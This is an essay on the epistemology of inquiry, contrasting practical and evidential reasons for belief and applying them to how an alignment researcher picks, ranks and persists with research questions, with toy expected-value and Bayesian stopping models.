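If Falbo is right, the conflict that troubled Friedman is an ordinary clash between practical and epistemic rationality. Robert Nozick described a mother who sees courtroom evidence that her son committed a grave crime. The evidence supports believing that he is guilty, but the belief would make her miserable, which is a practical reason against holding it. Philosophers have long accepted such clashes without concluding that norms of belief need revision.

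Falbo also thinks it useful to assess inquiry and belief separately, and borrows two characters from the philosopher Thomas Kelly to show why. One always believes exactly what it is epistemically rational to believe but never does the thinking needed to reach his goals. The other does everything needed but fails because his beliefs are pathologically irrational. In alignment research, the first might be a forecaster with excellent credences who never tests anything, and the second an energetic laboratory head who misreads every result.

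The gardening argument shows that a norm of inquiry isn't epistemic just because inquiry has an epistemic goal, but norms of inquiry could still be epistemic for some other reason. Even if the argument succeeds completely, the researcher's optimism would be epistemically irrational but practically useful, and Falbo grants for the sake of argument that there are practical reasons to believe things. Classifying norms of inquiry as practical doesn't establish that the researcher should follow the evidence when epistemic and practical norms conflict.

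### The focal-point view

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad distinguishes the two kinds of norm by what they apply to. Norms of inquiry apply to how someone inquires, and traditional norms of belief apply to the belief she ends up with. He uses Shelly Kagan's term "evaluative focal point" for anything people can evaluate, such as an action, an intention or a belief.

He starts from practical cases. Mudge walks past a lake where a child is drowning and flips a coin, resolving to save the child only if it lands heads. It does, and she saves the child. Mudge has the intention she ought to have, but she ought not to have left it to a coin. In the reverse case, a lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and at once goes for the nearest, although she can see signs that another needs help first. Given the urgency, a quick rule was the right way to decide, but it led her to the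 wrong swimmer. The two verdicts in each case are consistent, because one is about what she intends and the other is about how she decided.

Thorstad extends this to belief. Someone who watches the street when he should be counting windows inquires badly, but his beliefs about the street may be rational. So the traditional norms can stay as they are. Thorstad thinks this is also fairer to the philosophers who proposed them. Richard Feldman, a leading evidentialist, described evidentialism as a theory of what is rational at a given moment, which does not cover how to conduct inquiry over time.

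On this view, a boss who makes herself believe that her employees love her may be inquiring rationally, but her belief is irrational. Thorstad adds in a footnote that it is no longer obvious that her inquiry is rational once all her epistemic goals count, since one false belief may lead to many others. Likewise, the alignment researcher's optimism would be irrational even if cultivating it were a good research strategy.

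Falbo objects that norms of inquiry can also apply to beliefs. A norm of inquiry may forbid a belief that would obstruct an inquiry, and may permit or require one that would help it. Enzo's belief would then be rational by one norm and irrational by another. Thorstad treats at least some norms of inquiry as epistemic because he thinks they derive from the value of truth or knowledge. Both verdicts could therefore be epistemic, which would be the contradiction he meant to avoid.

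One could restrict norms of inquiry to what people do, so that they cover cultivating a belief but not having one. That is plausible for the man counting windows, because he is distracted by forming beliefs, not by having them. It is less plausible for Enzo or the alignment researcher. She keeps working because she remains optimistic, so if anything about her serves the inquiry, it is her continuing optimism. The objection therefore matters more for alignment than for the case that started the debate.

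### No epistemic norms of inquiry

Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, goes further and denies that there is any distinctively epistemic sense in which people ought to inquire. In his view, when someone ought to open, continue or close an inquiry, this is an ordinary "ought" that takes everything into account. He doesn't mean that ZIP is false or that epistemologists should ignore it.

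He argues that the arguments that persuaded philosophers to recognise a special kind of norm for belief don't carry over to inquiry. One of these, from Kelly, is that a reason for a belief must be something a person could base the belief on. A man who wants to go to heaven has a reason to look for evidence that God exists, but he cannot believe that God exists on the basis of that desire. Inquiry is different, because people do look up the weather on the basis of wanting a picnic.

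Another argument, by Nishi Shah, starts from how people deliberate. When someone asks whether to believe it will rain, she ends up asking whether it will rain, and only evidence helps her answer that. But someone who asks whether to investigate tomorrow's weather also has to consider how much the answer matters and what else she could be doing.

The same contrast appears in alignment research. To decide how confident to be, the researcher has to ask how likely success is, and she cannot reach a credence of 60% by reflecting that it would cheer her up. When she decides whether to run another experiment, her salary and her duty to colleagues are relevant, as well as her 10% estimate of success.

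Thorstad also supports his view with everyday judgments. If someone reading a stimulating philosophy book notices smoke outside the window, she should put the book down and investigate, even if she would learn more by reading on. A detective who goes home to her family in the evening does nothing wrong, although she could have stayed and gathered more evidence. Two philosophers have proposed an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about everything uncertain, and she would be violating it by going home.

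These judgments are hard to dispute, but they come from reflection on a few cases, not from surveys of what people say. The argument also leaves the burden of proof with defenders of epistemic norms of inquiry, whom Thorstad invites to offer better arguments. More importantly for keeping the two kinds of norm apart, he takes no stand on whether belief has a special kind of norm, and he thinks his view is compatible with practical reasons for belief. His view therefore supports the claim that practical reasons may govern inquiry, but the claim that evidence alone governs credence needs a separate defence.

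### Asking what to believe and what to take a stance on

On the practical view, and in Thorstad's later work, ZIP is not epistemic. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, accepts that it is and changes the norms of belief instead. A norm that a person ought to believe whatever she has excellent evidence for has problems even apart from inquiry. She has excellent evidence for far more claims than she can take in at once, and many of them are pointless, such as "either it is Tuesday or there is a camel in the kitchen".

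Haziza proposes a conditional norm that if a person has excellent evidence for a claim and takes any attitude towards it, she ought to believe it. This separates the question of what to believe from the question of what to take a stance on, and various non-epistemic considerations may bear on the second. A diner working out her share of the bill can ignore the conversation at the next table without breaking the norm, because she takes no stance on what the people there are saying. She also satisfies ZIP, so the two norms no longer conflict.

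Friedman's awkward result, that people may be permitted to hold beliefs they were not permitted to form, also looks less strange on this account. Haziza imagines an exam in which students may not use their phones. A student who takes a picture of himself during the exam breaks a rule by taking it, but not by having it afterwards. Likewise, if the diner eavesdrops, she should have been doing something else, but she need not give up what she learned.

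Of these accounts, this one comes closest to what the alignment researcher wants. She may consider her salary when deciding whether to take a stance on a new forecast this week, but any stance she takes has to follow the evidence.

But the reconciliation does not cover Enzo. The diner can satisfy both norms by taking no stance, but if Enzo's research really needs the false belief, it requires him to take a stance against the evidence. ZIP and the conditional norm then conflict again, this time over the content of his belief. To avoid this, Haziza would have to limit what ZIP can require.

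The norm for revising beliefs also has a gap. Haziza holds that a person with an unsupported belief ought to revise it if she reconsiders the matter. This is sensible for someone who is too busy to reconsider for an hour, but it would also allow an alignment researcher to keep an unsupported 60% credence for years if she never thought about it again. Keeping the two kinds of norm apart therefore requires a further norm about when to reconsider. Reconsidering is something she does, so practical reasons can support such a norm. For instance, if she is about to commit three more years to an agenda, what she would lose by being wrong is a reason to look at the odds again.

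### Correct beliefs and the authority of norms

Domínguez argues that ZIP would make bad distinctions between beliefs if it were epistemic. In one example, Erika is out for a walk with nothing else to do. She wonders whether the local cinema is showing her favourite film, checks a reliable website, and learns that it starts at eight. Eric, an estate agent, has five minutes to inspect a property before two buyers arrive. He thinks of the film, checks the same website, and forms the same belief, which leaves him no time to look at the bathroom.

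Eric should not have stopped his inspection. But if ZIP is an epistemic norm, he was also not epistemically permitted to form his belief about the film, although his evidence was as good as Erika's. They differ only in which question was most urgent for them, which depends on their practical situations. Domínguez acknowledges that evidence would still be necessary, so people could not believe whatever suits them. He objects that even excellent evidence would not make a belief epistemically permissible until practical considerations allowed the person to form it.

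Testimony creates a further problem. Marcus is sitting on a bench when he ought to be at home finishing a school assignment, and he sees a man run into number 12. He tells two policemen looking for a pickpocket where the man went. They can reasonably believe him if they find no sign that he is lying or mistaken, even though he should have been doing homework. Similarly, if a researcher estimated tractability from a forecast she read when she should have been finishing an experiment, a funder would have as much reason to rely on her estimate as if she had made it at the right time.

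Friedman could reply that a person's research agenda is epistemic, and that Eric and Erika therefore differ epistemically after all, so the examples count against her view without refuting it. Domínguez also responds to her challenge to explain why anyone should follow norms of belief that are not norms of inquiry. He suggests separating a norm's authority, meaning why people should care about it, from which beliefs are correct according to it. Even if people care about having well-supported beliefs only because they want answers to their questions, it does not follow that a belief is correct only if it helps with those questions. Giada's belief about the bird can be correct even if she has no reason to care whether it is.

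This account explains well why Enzo's belief is incorrect, but less well why he should give it up. If he has no interest in whether his colleagues like him, the norm he violates has little authority over him on this account. The alignment researcher does have an interest in the tractability question, because whether she should stay depends partly on the odds of success, so the norms for answering it have authority for her.

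UC Irvine's *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, the abstract of a talk by Cao, more recently proposes dividing the norms of belief themselves into two sets. One set guides people who are trying to gain knowledge, and Cao agrees with Friedman that these norms need significant revision. The other provides universal standards that people use to hold one another to account when they pass knowledge on. According to Cao, the apparent conflict arises because philosophers mistake one kind of norm for the other.

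This fits the cases of Eric and Marcus well. Eric needed guidance about where to direct his attention, and the police needed a standard for judging what Marcus told them. Similarly, an alignment researcher planning her week needs guidance, and a funder reading her 10% estimate needs a standard for judging it. But both sets of norms apply to beliefs, so the revised norms for inquirers could allow Enzo to think he is popular while the public standards ruled it out. Giving the two answers different functions would remove the contradiction, but Enzo still wouldn't know what to believe. The two sets of norms can be kept apart only if the norms for inquirers also never recommend a belief that goes against the evidence.

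### The minimal form of the separation

The separation requires only that practical reasons never count in favour of a credence, though they may affect which matters a person attends to. It doesn't depend on most of what these philosophers disagree about, such as whether norms of inquiry are practical or whether there are two independent domains.

A little notation makes the claim more exact. Let E be the researcher's evidence about whether alignment work will succeed in time, and let f(E) be the credence which that evidence supports. The minimal separation is that when she considers the question, her credence c should be

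c = f(E).

Practical reasons may affect what she reads, and so what ends up in her evidence, E. They may also affect when she stops reading and works out f(E), the credence that E supports. They don't affect f. If E supports a credence of 10%, her need to pay a mortgage doesn't change that.

Some facts, such as the effect of hope on her work, can be both practical reasons and evidence. They enter E like any other fact and affect her credence only as evidence.

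Evidence may also be too vague to support a single credence. Suppose hers supports anything from 8% to 12%. Someone might allow her to choose 12% because it is better for morale. Strictly, the minimal separation rules this out, since morale would be counting in favour of a credence, although she may hold 12% without any such reason. Allowing practical reasons to break such ties would be a small concession, and it would still not justify a credence of 60%.

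The minimal separation permits a researcher to leave a forecast unread for a week, so it does not require her credence to be up to date at every moment. It also does not forbid her to make herself optimistic by indirect means, such as avoiding discouraging evidence. It implies that her reasons for doing so are reasons for an action and do not support the resulting credence. Whether the action is wise is a practical question, and the harm that misplaced confidence can do counts heavily against it.

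### Who can accept it

Haziza can accept the minimal separation most easily, since under the conditional norm non-epistemic considerations may already determine what to take a stance on, while the evidence determines what that stance should be. Domínguez can accept it too, because on his proposal the standards for correct belief do not depend on anyone's interests. Cao can accept it for the public standards, and could extend it to the norms that guide inquirers.

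The minimal separation, which rules out practical reasons to believe, is compatible with Falbo's view and both of Thorstad's, but none of the three entails it. Falbo holds that practical considerations never make a belief epistemically rational, which leaves room for practical reasons to believe. In his earlier paper, Thorstad is sympathetic to the idea that the most interesting norms of belief are epistemic, and notes that this is compatible with some non-epistemic reasons for belief. Anyone who holds one of these views and wants the separation needs a further argument, such as Kelly's or Shah's.

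Friedman can accept the claim about attention, since in her own example a man ignores the street for the sake of his business. It is less clear whether she can accept the claim about credence. Domínguez quotes a footnote in which Friedman expects a revised epistemology to permit believing what the evidence supports when this serves one's inquiries "in the right sorts of ways". On that view, a belief must be supported by evidence as well as useful to inquiry, and Enzo's belief is not supported. But ZIP, as Friedman states it, does not require that a belief used as a means to inquiry be supported by evidence.

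Friedman could add such a limit. If it came from outside inquiry, she would have to give up the unity view, as Falbo's argument implies. But it might come from inquiry itself. Enzo's belief helps with his experiments, but it also settles the question of whether his colleagues like him, and wishful thinking is a hopeless way to settle that question. A norm that required each belief to be a good way of settling its own question would be a norm of inquiry, and it would rule out both Enzo's belief and the researcher's optimism. Friedman would then have to explain why this norm still applies when a more important inquiry is at stake, since she lets important inquiries override the permission to believe on good evidence. She has left open whether there is a blanket rule against believing on bad evidence, so her current view neither includes nor excludes the minimal separation.

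Someone who believes in practical reasons for belief would reject the word "never". She can agree that practical reasons direct attention, and even that evidence is usually what matters, and still think that the value of having a belief can be a genuine reason to have it. Philosophers have suggested such reasons for thinking the best of one's friends or for having faith in humanity. She would dispute either Kelly's premise that a reason for a belief must be something a person can base it on, or his claim that nobody can base a belief on its benefits. Thorstad lists Leite, Rinard and McCormick among those who have objected to this part of Kelly's argument.

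A common answer to her is that the benefits of a belief are reasons to get oneself to believe it, which is an action, and not reasons for the belief itself. She may reply that this only redescribes the reason. The disagreement matters to the alignment researcher because, if the benefits count directly, a large enough boost to the researcher's work could in principle mean that she ought to have 60% credence when her evidence supports 10%. A defender of the higher credence would still have to weigh the boost against the harm of misplaced confidence, and show that the researcher could not have worked just as hard at 10%.

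## Choosing which alignment question to pursue

The separation lets practical reasons decide which alignment question a researcher takes up, but it doesn't settle how she should weigh them. Friedman partly addresses this in her remarks on the bottleneck, the point at which a person has to pick a few of her open questions to investigate. The person can rank them by how curious she is, how badly she needs to know, how valuable an answer would be, how valuable the investigation would be in itself, how likely she is to get an answer and how difficult the work is. Friedman thinks all of these matter, along with the person's beliefs about them, but she doesn't combine them into a formula. Her examples of investigation include a missing bill and a broken computer.

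### Added chance, value and cost

For alignment, expected value offers a simple way to combine most of these factors:

net value = added chance of an answer × value of the answer − cost

The added chance, written earlier as p − q, is how much the researcher's work raises the chance of an answer. It is small for a question that other people will soon answer, however easy the question is. The value is how much an answer would help, measured in any consistent unit. The cost covers money, effort and side effects, such as results that help companies build dangerous systems faster. It should leave out the other questions she could have worked on, because comparing scores already accounts for them. Curiosity has no term of its own, but it raises the added chance by making her work harder and lowers the cost by making the work less of a burden.

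Imagine she has to choose between two questions that would take her the same effort. Question A is how to make today's chatbots refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Question B is how to find out what an AI system knows when people cannot check its answers. The scores below use invented numbers and leave out the effort.

| Option | Added chance | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 percentage points | 10 | 0.4 |
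| B | 1 percentage point | 100 | 1.0 |
| B, with half the work | 0.5 points | 100 | 0.5 |
| B, with a quarter of the work | 0.25 points | 100 | 0.25 |

Morale aside, B is much the better choice, even though she is less likely to make progress on it. But B depresses her, and low morale would reduce the work she does on it. Suppose her added chance of success shrinks in proportion. B is still better if she does half the work she would do at her best, but A is better if she does only a quarter. The two are equally good at 40%.

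Her credences about how hard the two questions are stay the same in every row. The added chance falls because she does less work, and she can learn how much less from how she has spent her time. So morale can change which question she chooses without making either one seem easier.

She could also choose A through worse reasoning. Suppose she would work equally well on both questions but prefers A because she likes the people in that laboratory. If she tells herself that her work would add 12 points instead of 4, A scores 1.2 and beats B. The inflated figure hides her real reason and will mislead anyone who uses it to plan a budget. If good company matters to her, she can openly count it as a benefit of A and see how much progress on alignment she is giving up for it.

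The scores are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. If B is worth 30 instead of 100, it scores 0.3, which is no longer the highest score. Halving her work also may not simply halve the added chance, since B might take two years of uninterrupted study before any progress is possible, and then half the work could achieve nothing. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows her which guess the choice depends on.

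### Pursuit and acceptance

Scientists have long had to choose between a likely theory and an unlikely one that might matter more. In 1980 most medical researchers believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Marshall and Warren began to work on the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, and this work later won them the Nobel Prize. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, stresses that the evidence was against their theory at the time. Treatments that assumed the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. But Marshall and Warren had observed bacteria from stomachs, and they knew of a weakness in the study's staining method, so their theory was still plausible, though not probable.

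Fleisher thinks it was rational for them to work on the theory before they had good grounds to believe it. He relies on a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1978 between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory is a settled commitment, much like belief, and requires evidence. Pursuing a theory means doing research on it, which can be reasonable even when the evidence favours a rival. Laudan wanted to explain why scientists may leave a successful theory for a new one, even though new theories almost always start with less evidence.

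This argument should not rely on the Nobel Prize. The choice to study the bacteria would have been just as reasonable if they had turned out to be harmless, and many people who defied a consensus were wrong.

Fleisher calls features of a theory that favour pursuing it "promise reasons". One is testability. Most testable theories are false, so testability is hardly evidence that a theory is true, but a test moves inquiry forward whatever the result. Another is a good analogy. Physicists, for example, pictured the atoms of a gas as billiard balls and drew new predictions from the picture. Even an anomaly, a fact that a theory can't easily explain, can be a reason to work on the theory while counting against its truth. Some sixteenth-century astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe did fruitful research while trying to remove the anomalies in their theory, even though it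 was false.

Failures can be valuable in alignment too, but a score that counts only successful answers leaves them out. Suppose that in working on B the researcher also has a 30% chance of showing that a popular method does not work, and that this result is worth 2 on the same scale and would not have been produced by anyone else. This adds 0.6 to B's score, bringing it to 1.6 when she works at her best. If she does only a quarter of the work, B scores 0.4, the same as A.

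In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, Fleisher argues that reasons of this sort explain why people who pursue improbable theories can be courageous rather than reckless. He holds that courage requires sensitivity to what would make inquiry succeed. So an alignment researcher isn't reckless just because her agenda has a 1% chance of success, but she isn't courageous if she chose it for the glamour of long odds. She can develop the agenda, and even endorse it, without believing that it will work.

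### Dividing researchers among questions

The best question for one researcher depends on what the others are working on. Fleisher supposes, for simplicity, that a rational credence in the bacterial theory in 1980 was about 0.15, while almost no researchers were working on it. He relates the case to Philip Kitcher's 1990 argument that some ways of dividing researchers among theories are better for a science than others.

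A toy model shows why. Assume that exactly one of the two theories is true, that the field has ten researchers, and that each researcher who works on the true theory has an independent 50% chance of proving it. If a researchers study acid and b study bacteria, the chance that the field proves the true theory is

0.85 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.15 × (1 − 0.5^b).

With all ten on acid, this comes to 84.9%. Moving one of them to bacteria raises it to 92.3%, and the best division, six on acid and four on bacteria, gives 97.7%. All ten can hold the same credence of 0.15 in the bacterial theory throughout. The four who study it don't have to find it likely, because with so many people already working on acid, one more would add very little.

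Neglect can therefore be a good reason to pursue a theory. As Fleisher points out, it is also evidence against the theory, since other people may have passed it over because they thought it unlikely. It should lower a researcher's credence in the theory, even though it may strengthen her case for working on it. If she finds that nobody is working on question B, her estimate of the added chance should go up because nobody is about to answer B before her, and down if several capable people tried B and got nowhere. She can often find out whether they did by asking them.

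A consensus can make neglect worse, because a field that has rejected a theory tends to discourage further work on it. Marshall and Warren apparently had trouble getting people to take up their first results. Fleisher counts the chance to break a premature consensus as a separate reason to pursue a theory, provided the theory is still a live option. He adds this condition to exclude people such as flat-earthers, who also defy a consensus but have no good answer to the evidence against their view.

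Someone could assign the ten researchers in the toy model to questions, but real researchers choose for themselves, and if they all rush to a neglected question it stops being neglected. Much of the literature after Kitcher is about rewards that might spread people out. Michael Strevens, for example, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, because it draws ambitious people towards less popular hypotheses, where they have less competition. Also, unlike the rival ulcer theories, several alignment agendas might work, or they might work only in combination. Spreading out helps less if progress on a question requires a large team.

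### Reasons that support a choice and reasons that only explain it

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which lead someone to act. A salary may motivate a researcher to work on question A without making A the better question. Impact clearly supports a choice, since the rule measures it. Neglect and skill support a choice by raising the added chance, although being good at A does not favour A if the researcher would be equally good at B.

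Morale is harder to classify, and two of Fleisher's cases bear on it. Archer is an archaeologist who cares about the weather and not about the truth. He can study the hypothesis that a style of pottery has a Mayan origin, in a pleasant climate and a crowded field, or the hypothesis that it has an Inuit origin, in a harsh climate where almost nobody is working. Fleisher thinks that Archer has a reason to study the Inuit hypothesis whatever he wants, and that he can be criticised as an inquirer if he chooses the Mayan one for the weather. Sammy is a scientist who is slightly more productive in the afternoon after a good sandwich. She has to choose between two theories, and the laboratory for one is near her favourite sandwich shop.

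The shop would help Sammy's research, but Fleisher denies that it is an epistemic reason to choose that theory. He argues that people can't weigh every small influence on their work, and that they give too much weight to the few they happen to think of. So inquirers do better if they ignore whole classes of weak considerations, including food, scenic views and the weather.

That argument does not cover severe discouragement. A sandwich makes a slight difference to an afternoon, but in the example of A and B, low morale cut the researcher's work by three quarters and reversed her choice. She should probably ignore small differences in mood, as Fleisher recommends for sandwiches, and check large ones against a record of what she has done. "It would make me miserable" is also a convenient excuse for avoiding a hard question. She should also ask whether she can improve her morale. If a congenial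 colleague would raise her work on B from a quarter of its usual amount to half, B is again the better choice.

Fleisher would call morale an ordinary practical reason and reserve "epistemic" for considerations such as testability and neglect. Thorstad denies that inquiry has distinctively epistemic norms. The alignment researcher can choose a question without settling this dispute, since neither philosopher denies that practical reasons can bear on what she should do overall.

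In Syndicate's symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Alexandra Peláez observes that a person may be wasting his time by looking into a conspiracy theory and still do it well, by using reliable sources and weighing the evidence against it. His reasons for starting don't determine the standards that apply once he has started. Similarly, a researcher who took up question A to pay her rent still shouldn't overlook a failed experiment. Thorstad replies that such standards need not be distinctively epistemic. He doesn't adopt the idea that an inquiry can be good or bad simply as an inquiry, but he thinks it is compatible with his view.

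Funding is a good reason to choose a question when it changes what a researcher can do. If she could get a grant for question A but would have to work on question B in the evenings, and could give it only a quarter of the effort, she has good reason to choose A. If she could get a grant for either question and A merely pays more, the extra money is a reason for her to prefer A, but it doesn't affect which question matters more for alignment.

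Commercial benefit mostly explains why a question gets studied, rather than giving a researcher a reason to choose it. A company will pay for research that makes its products more reliable, and this brings in money and computing power. But the company would probably have paid for that research without her, so her choice adds little to the chance that it gets done. Anything that makes AI more profitable may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Commercial benefit supports her choice only if the extra resources outweigh both drawbacks.

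### How experts rank research areas

Funders face the same choice on a larger scale. To help them, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment, in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score of at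 most 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
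| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Practical work on evaluation and monitoring ranked highest. Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as broad optimism. This optimism is about the marginal value of research, so someone can agree that $10 million would bring measurable progress in monitoring AI agents and still expect the field to run out of time.

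The ranking is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. Two of the 15 areas listed as most promising have average tractability ratings of 3.86 and 3.50, below the stated cut-off of 4. Respondents chose which areas to rate, and because they were anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured their own research areas. O'Brien and colleagues warn readers to take the results as directional.

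Like the choice rule, the promise score multiplies a value by a measure of progress, but it can rank questions in the opposite order because it uses levels of agreement, which don't measure amounts. A respondent who strongly agrees that an area would significantly reduce severe harm gives it a 5, whether the harm she has in mind is an accident that kills 200 people or the end of humanity. In the earlier example, B was worth ten times as much as A and had the higher expected value. But a respondent might give A a 4 for importance and a 5 for tractability, and B a 5 and a 2, so that A scores 20 and B scores 10. O'Brien and colleagues partly make up for this by separately listing the areas that respondents considered important but hard, and by suggesting larger and longer programmes for them.

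Their score also has no term for harmful side effects. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers create those abilities and cancel out the safety benefit. Under the choice rule, this risk would count against pursuing that research.

Some funders seem to look for questions that companies have reason to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may want to understate what its models can do to meet regulatory standards, so it may spend too little on tests for hidden abilities. The foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. One of those areas was whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from evaluators.

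### The charge that researchers choose easy questions

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. The 2025 respondents rated it important but only moderately tractable. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) uses this problem to argue that most people in AI safety are working on the wrong questions. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, the field rewards work on easy problems, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

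The first of Wentworth's two explanations is selection. Alice, an imaginary newcomer, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is hard to measure whether his work improves humanity's chances. As this repeats, the people left in the field are mostly like Bob.

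The other explanation is that people flinch from hard questions. Carol studies the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier version. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for instance by saying that the easier version will be a useful step or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

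Wentworth does not count how many researchers resemble his Alice, Bob and Carol. He assumes, with links to other posts for the arguments, that most of the field works on questions because they are easy, and he apologises to the researchers whose motives he guesses at. He also concedes that selection would favour easy questions even if they were the right ones to work on, so selection cannot show that the field has chosen badly.

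The best reply to Wentworth, made by a later reviewer of his post, is that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The choice rule supports this. If Alice's work would add only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of an answer worth 100, it scores 0.01, and question A scores forty times as much. Wentworth agrees with Alice that she couldn't make progress. It would make no sense to criticise her for leaving, or to expect everyone to stay with questions they can't advance.

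But the reply works only if the easier question has some value for alignment, because a better chance of getting a worthless answer is worth nothing. Carol's justifications may well be true, since partial results do sometimes add up. Wentworth objects to her deciding that the easier work is useful only after she has turned away from the harder problem. She could guard against this by writing down, before she starts, how an answer would help someone with the harder problem, and by asking a person who works on that problem whether they would use it.

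The streetlight effect can also distort a funder's judgment. The tractability statement in the 2025 survey was about "significant, measurable advancements", and Wentworth thinks the field over-rewards measurable progress. A funder who relied on that statement alone would tend to renew Bob's grant.

Researchers at the centre of the field agree that they have not yet met the hardest version of the problem. Transformer quotes Jan Leike as saying that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. The present work can still be worth doing, since people have to start with the systems they have. Whether success with those systems is evidence about later ones is a separate question.

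Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because he has seen such people find ways to start on problems where others see none. Their work would add more to the chance of answering the hard questions than other people's would, so the rule gives them a reason to take up those questions. This is compatible with Alice's decision to do something else.

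### Planning for favourable worlds

If a question seems hopeless in the most likely future, a researcher may plan for a less likely one in which her work could succeed. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends something like this. In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player with one out left plays as though she will draw it, because without it she will lose whatever she does. She can do this while knowing that the card probably won't come, and she would be foolish to make a large side bet that it will.

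Treated as a rule of choice, planning for favourable worlds follows from the rule for added chance. The researcher lists the ways the world might be, estimates how much her work would add in each, and weights each figure by her credence in that world. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a world in which alignment is easy, 40% to one in which it is difficult but possible, and 30% to one in which nobody can solve it in time. She thinks her work would raise the chance of success by 0.1 points in the easy world, where other people would nearly always succeed without her, by 2 points in the difficult world and by nothing in the hopeless one. Her overall contribution is

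0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.83 points.

Almost all of the difference she expects to make comes from the difficult world, so she can reasonably plan as if she lived there, though her credence that she does is still 40%. The easy world is a poor one to plan for because she makes so little difference in it, even though it is the most pleasant of the three.

Yudkowsky warns against doing this repeatedly. Someone who has allowed herself one convenient assumption finds it easy to add another, and soon her plan is for a world that is almost certainly not the real one. She might assume that powerful AI will arrive late, that companies will share their safety results, and that one particular training method will keep working on much stronger systems. If each assumption has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

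0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

An agenda that would add 5 points if all three assumptions held then adds 0.135 points on average. A dull agenda that adds 0.2 points without needing any of them is better. If she had accounted for only the first assumption, she would have estimated 1.5 points for the 5-point agenda.

Independence is also an assumption. If AI arrives late, companies may be under less pressure and more willing to share results. If the first assumption has a probability of 0.3, the second 0.6 given the first, and the third 0.8 given both, the joint probability is 0.144, more than five times the 0.027 that independence gives. One assumption can also make another less likely, and then the joint probability falls below 0.027. The researcher therefore has to estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones are true, and use the joint probability, not the 5 points,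 when she compares this agenda with others.

Groups of researchers have a further reason to keep track of their assumptions. If everyone in a field plans for late arrival because it gives most agendas time to work, an early arrival leaves them all unprepared. As with the ulcer researchers, a field can do better when some of its members work on the less likely case, even if everyone agrees on how unlikely it is.

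## How long to persist and when to stop

After choosing a question, a researcher will have to decide many times whether to stay with it, and she will then have results to consider. Each failed year is some evidence that her approach cannot work, so her credence in it should fall. After a few years she may have much less reason to expect success, but her practical reasons to continue may be unchanged, since an answer would be worth as much as before and her colleagues still depend on her.

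ZIP offers little guidance on how long to persist with an inquiry. Friedman asks whether a person must take the means to an answer right away or may delay, and for how long, but sets these questions aside and considers only urgent inquiries. Alignment research takes years, and ZIP doesn't settle when someone should give up on an answer she still wants.

### A stopping model

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how the credence and the practical reasons can combine. A researcher starts with a credence of 0.3 that an approach is workable. Each year of work has a 0.2 chance of producing the answer if the approach is workable, and no chance if it isn't. A year of work uses resources worth 2, in the same units as the value of an answer.

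Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence on evidence, gives her credence after n failed years:

credence = (0.3 × 0.8^n) / (0.3 × 0.8^n + 0.7).

The numerator is the chance that the approach is workable and has still failed n times. The denominator adds the 0.7 chance that it was never workable. After one failure, the credence that the approach is workable is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 0.26.

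Her chance of success in the coming year is this credence times 0.2, so she should continue while

credence × 0.2 × value > 2.

She only has to look one year ahead, because in this model failure always lowers the credence. If the next year of work isn't worthwhile, no later year will be either.

| Failed years | Credence that the approach is workable | Expected gain from the next year, if an answer is worth 100 | The same, if it is worth 1,000 |
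|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 6.0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 6 | 0.101 | 2.02 | 20.2 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 1.65 | 16.5 |
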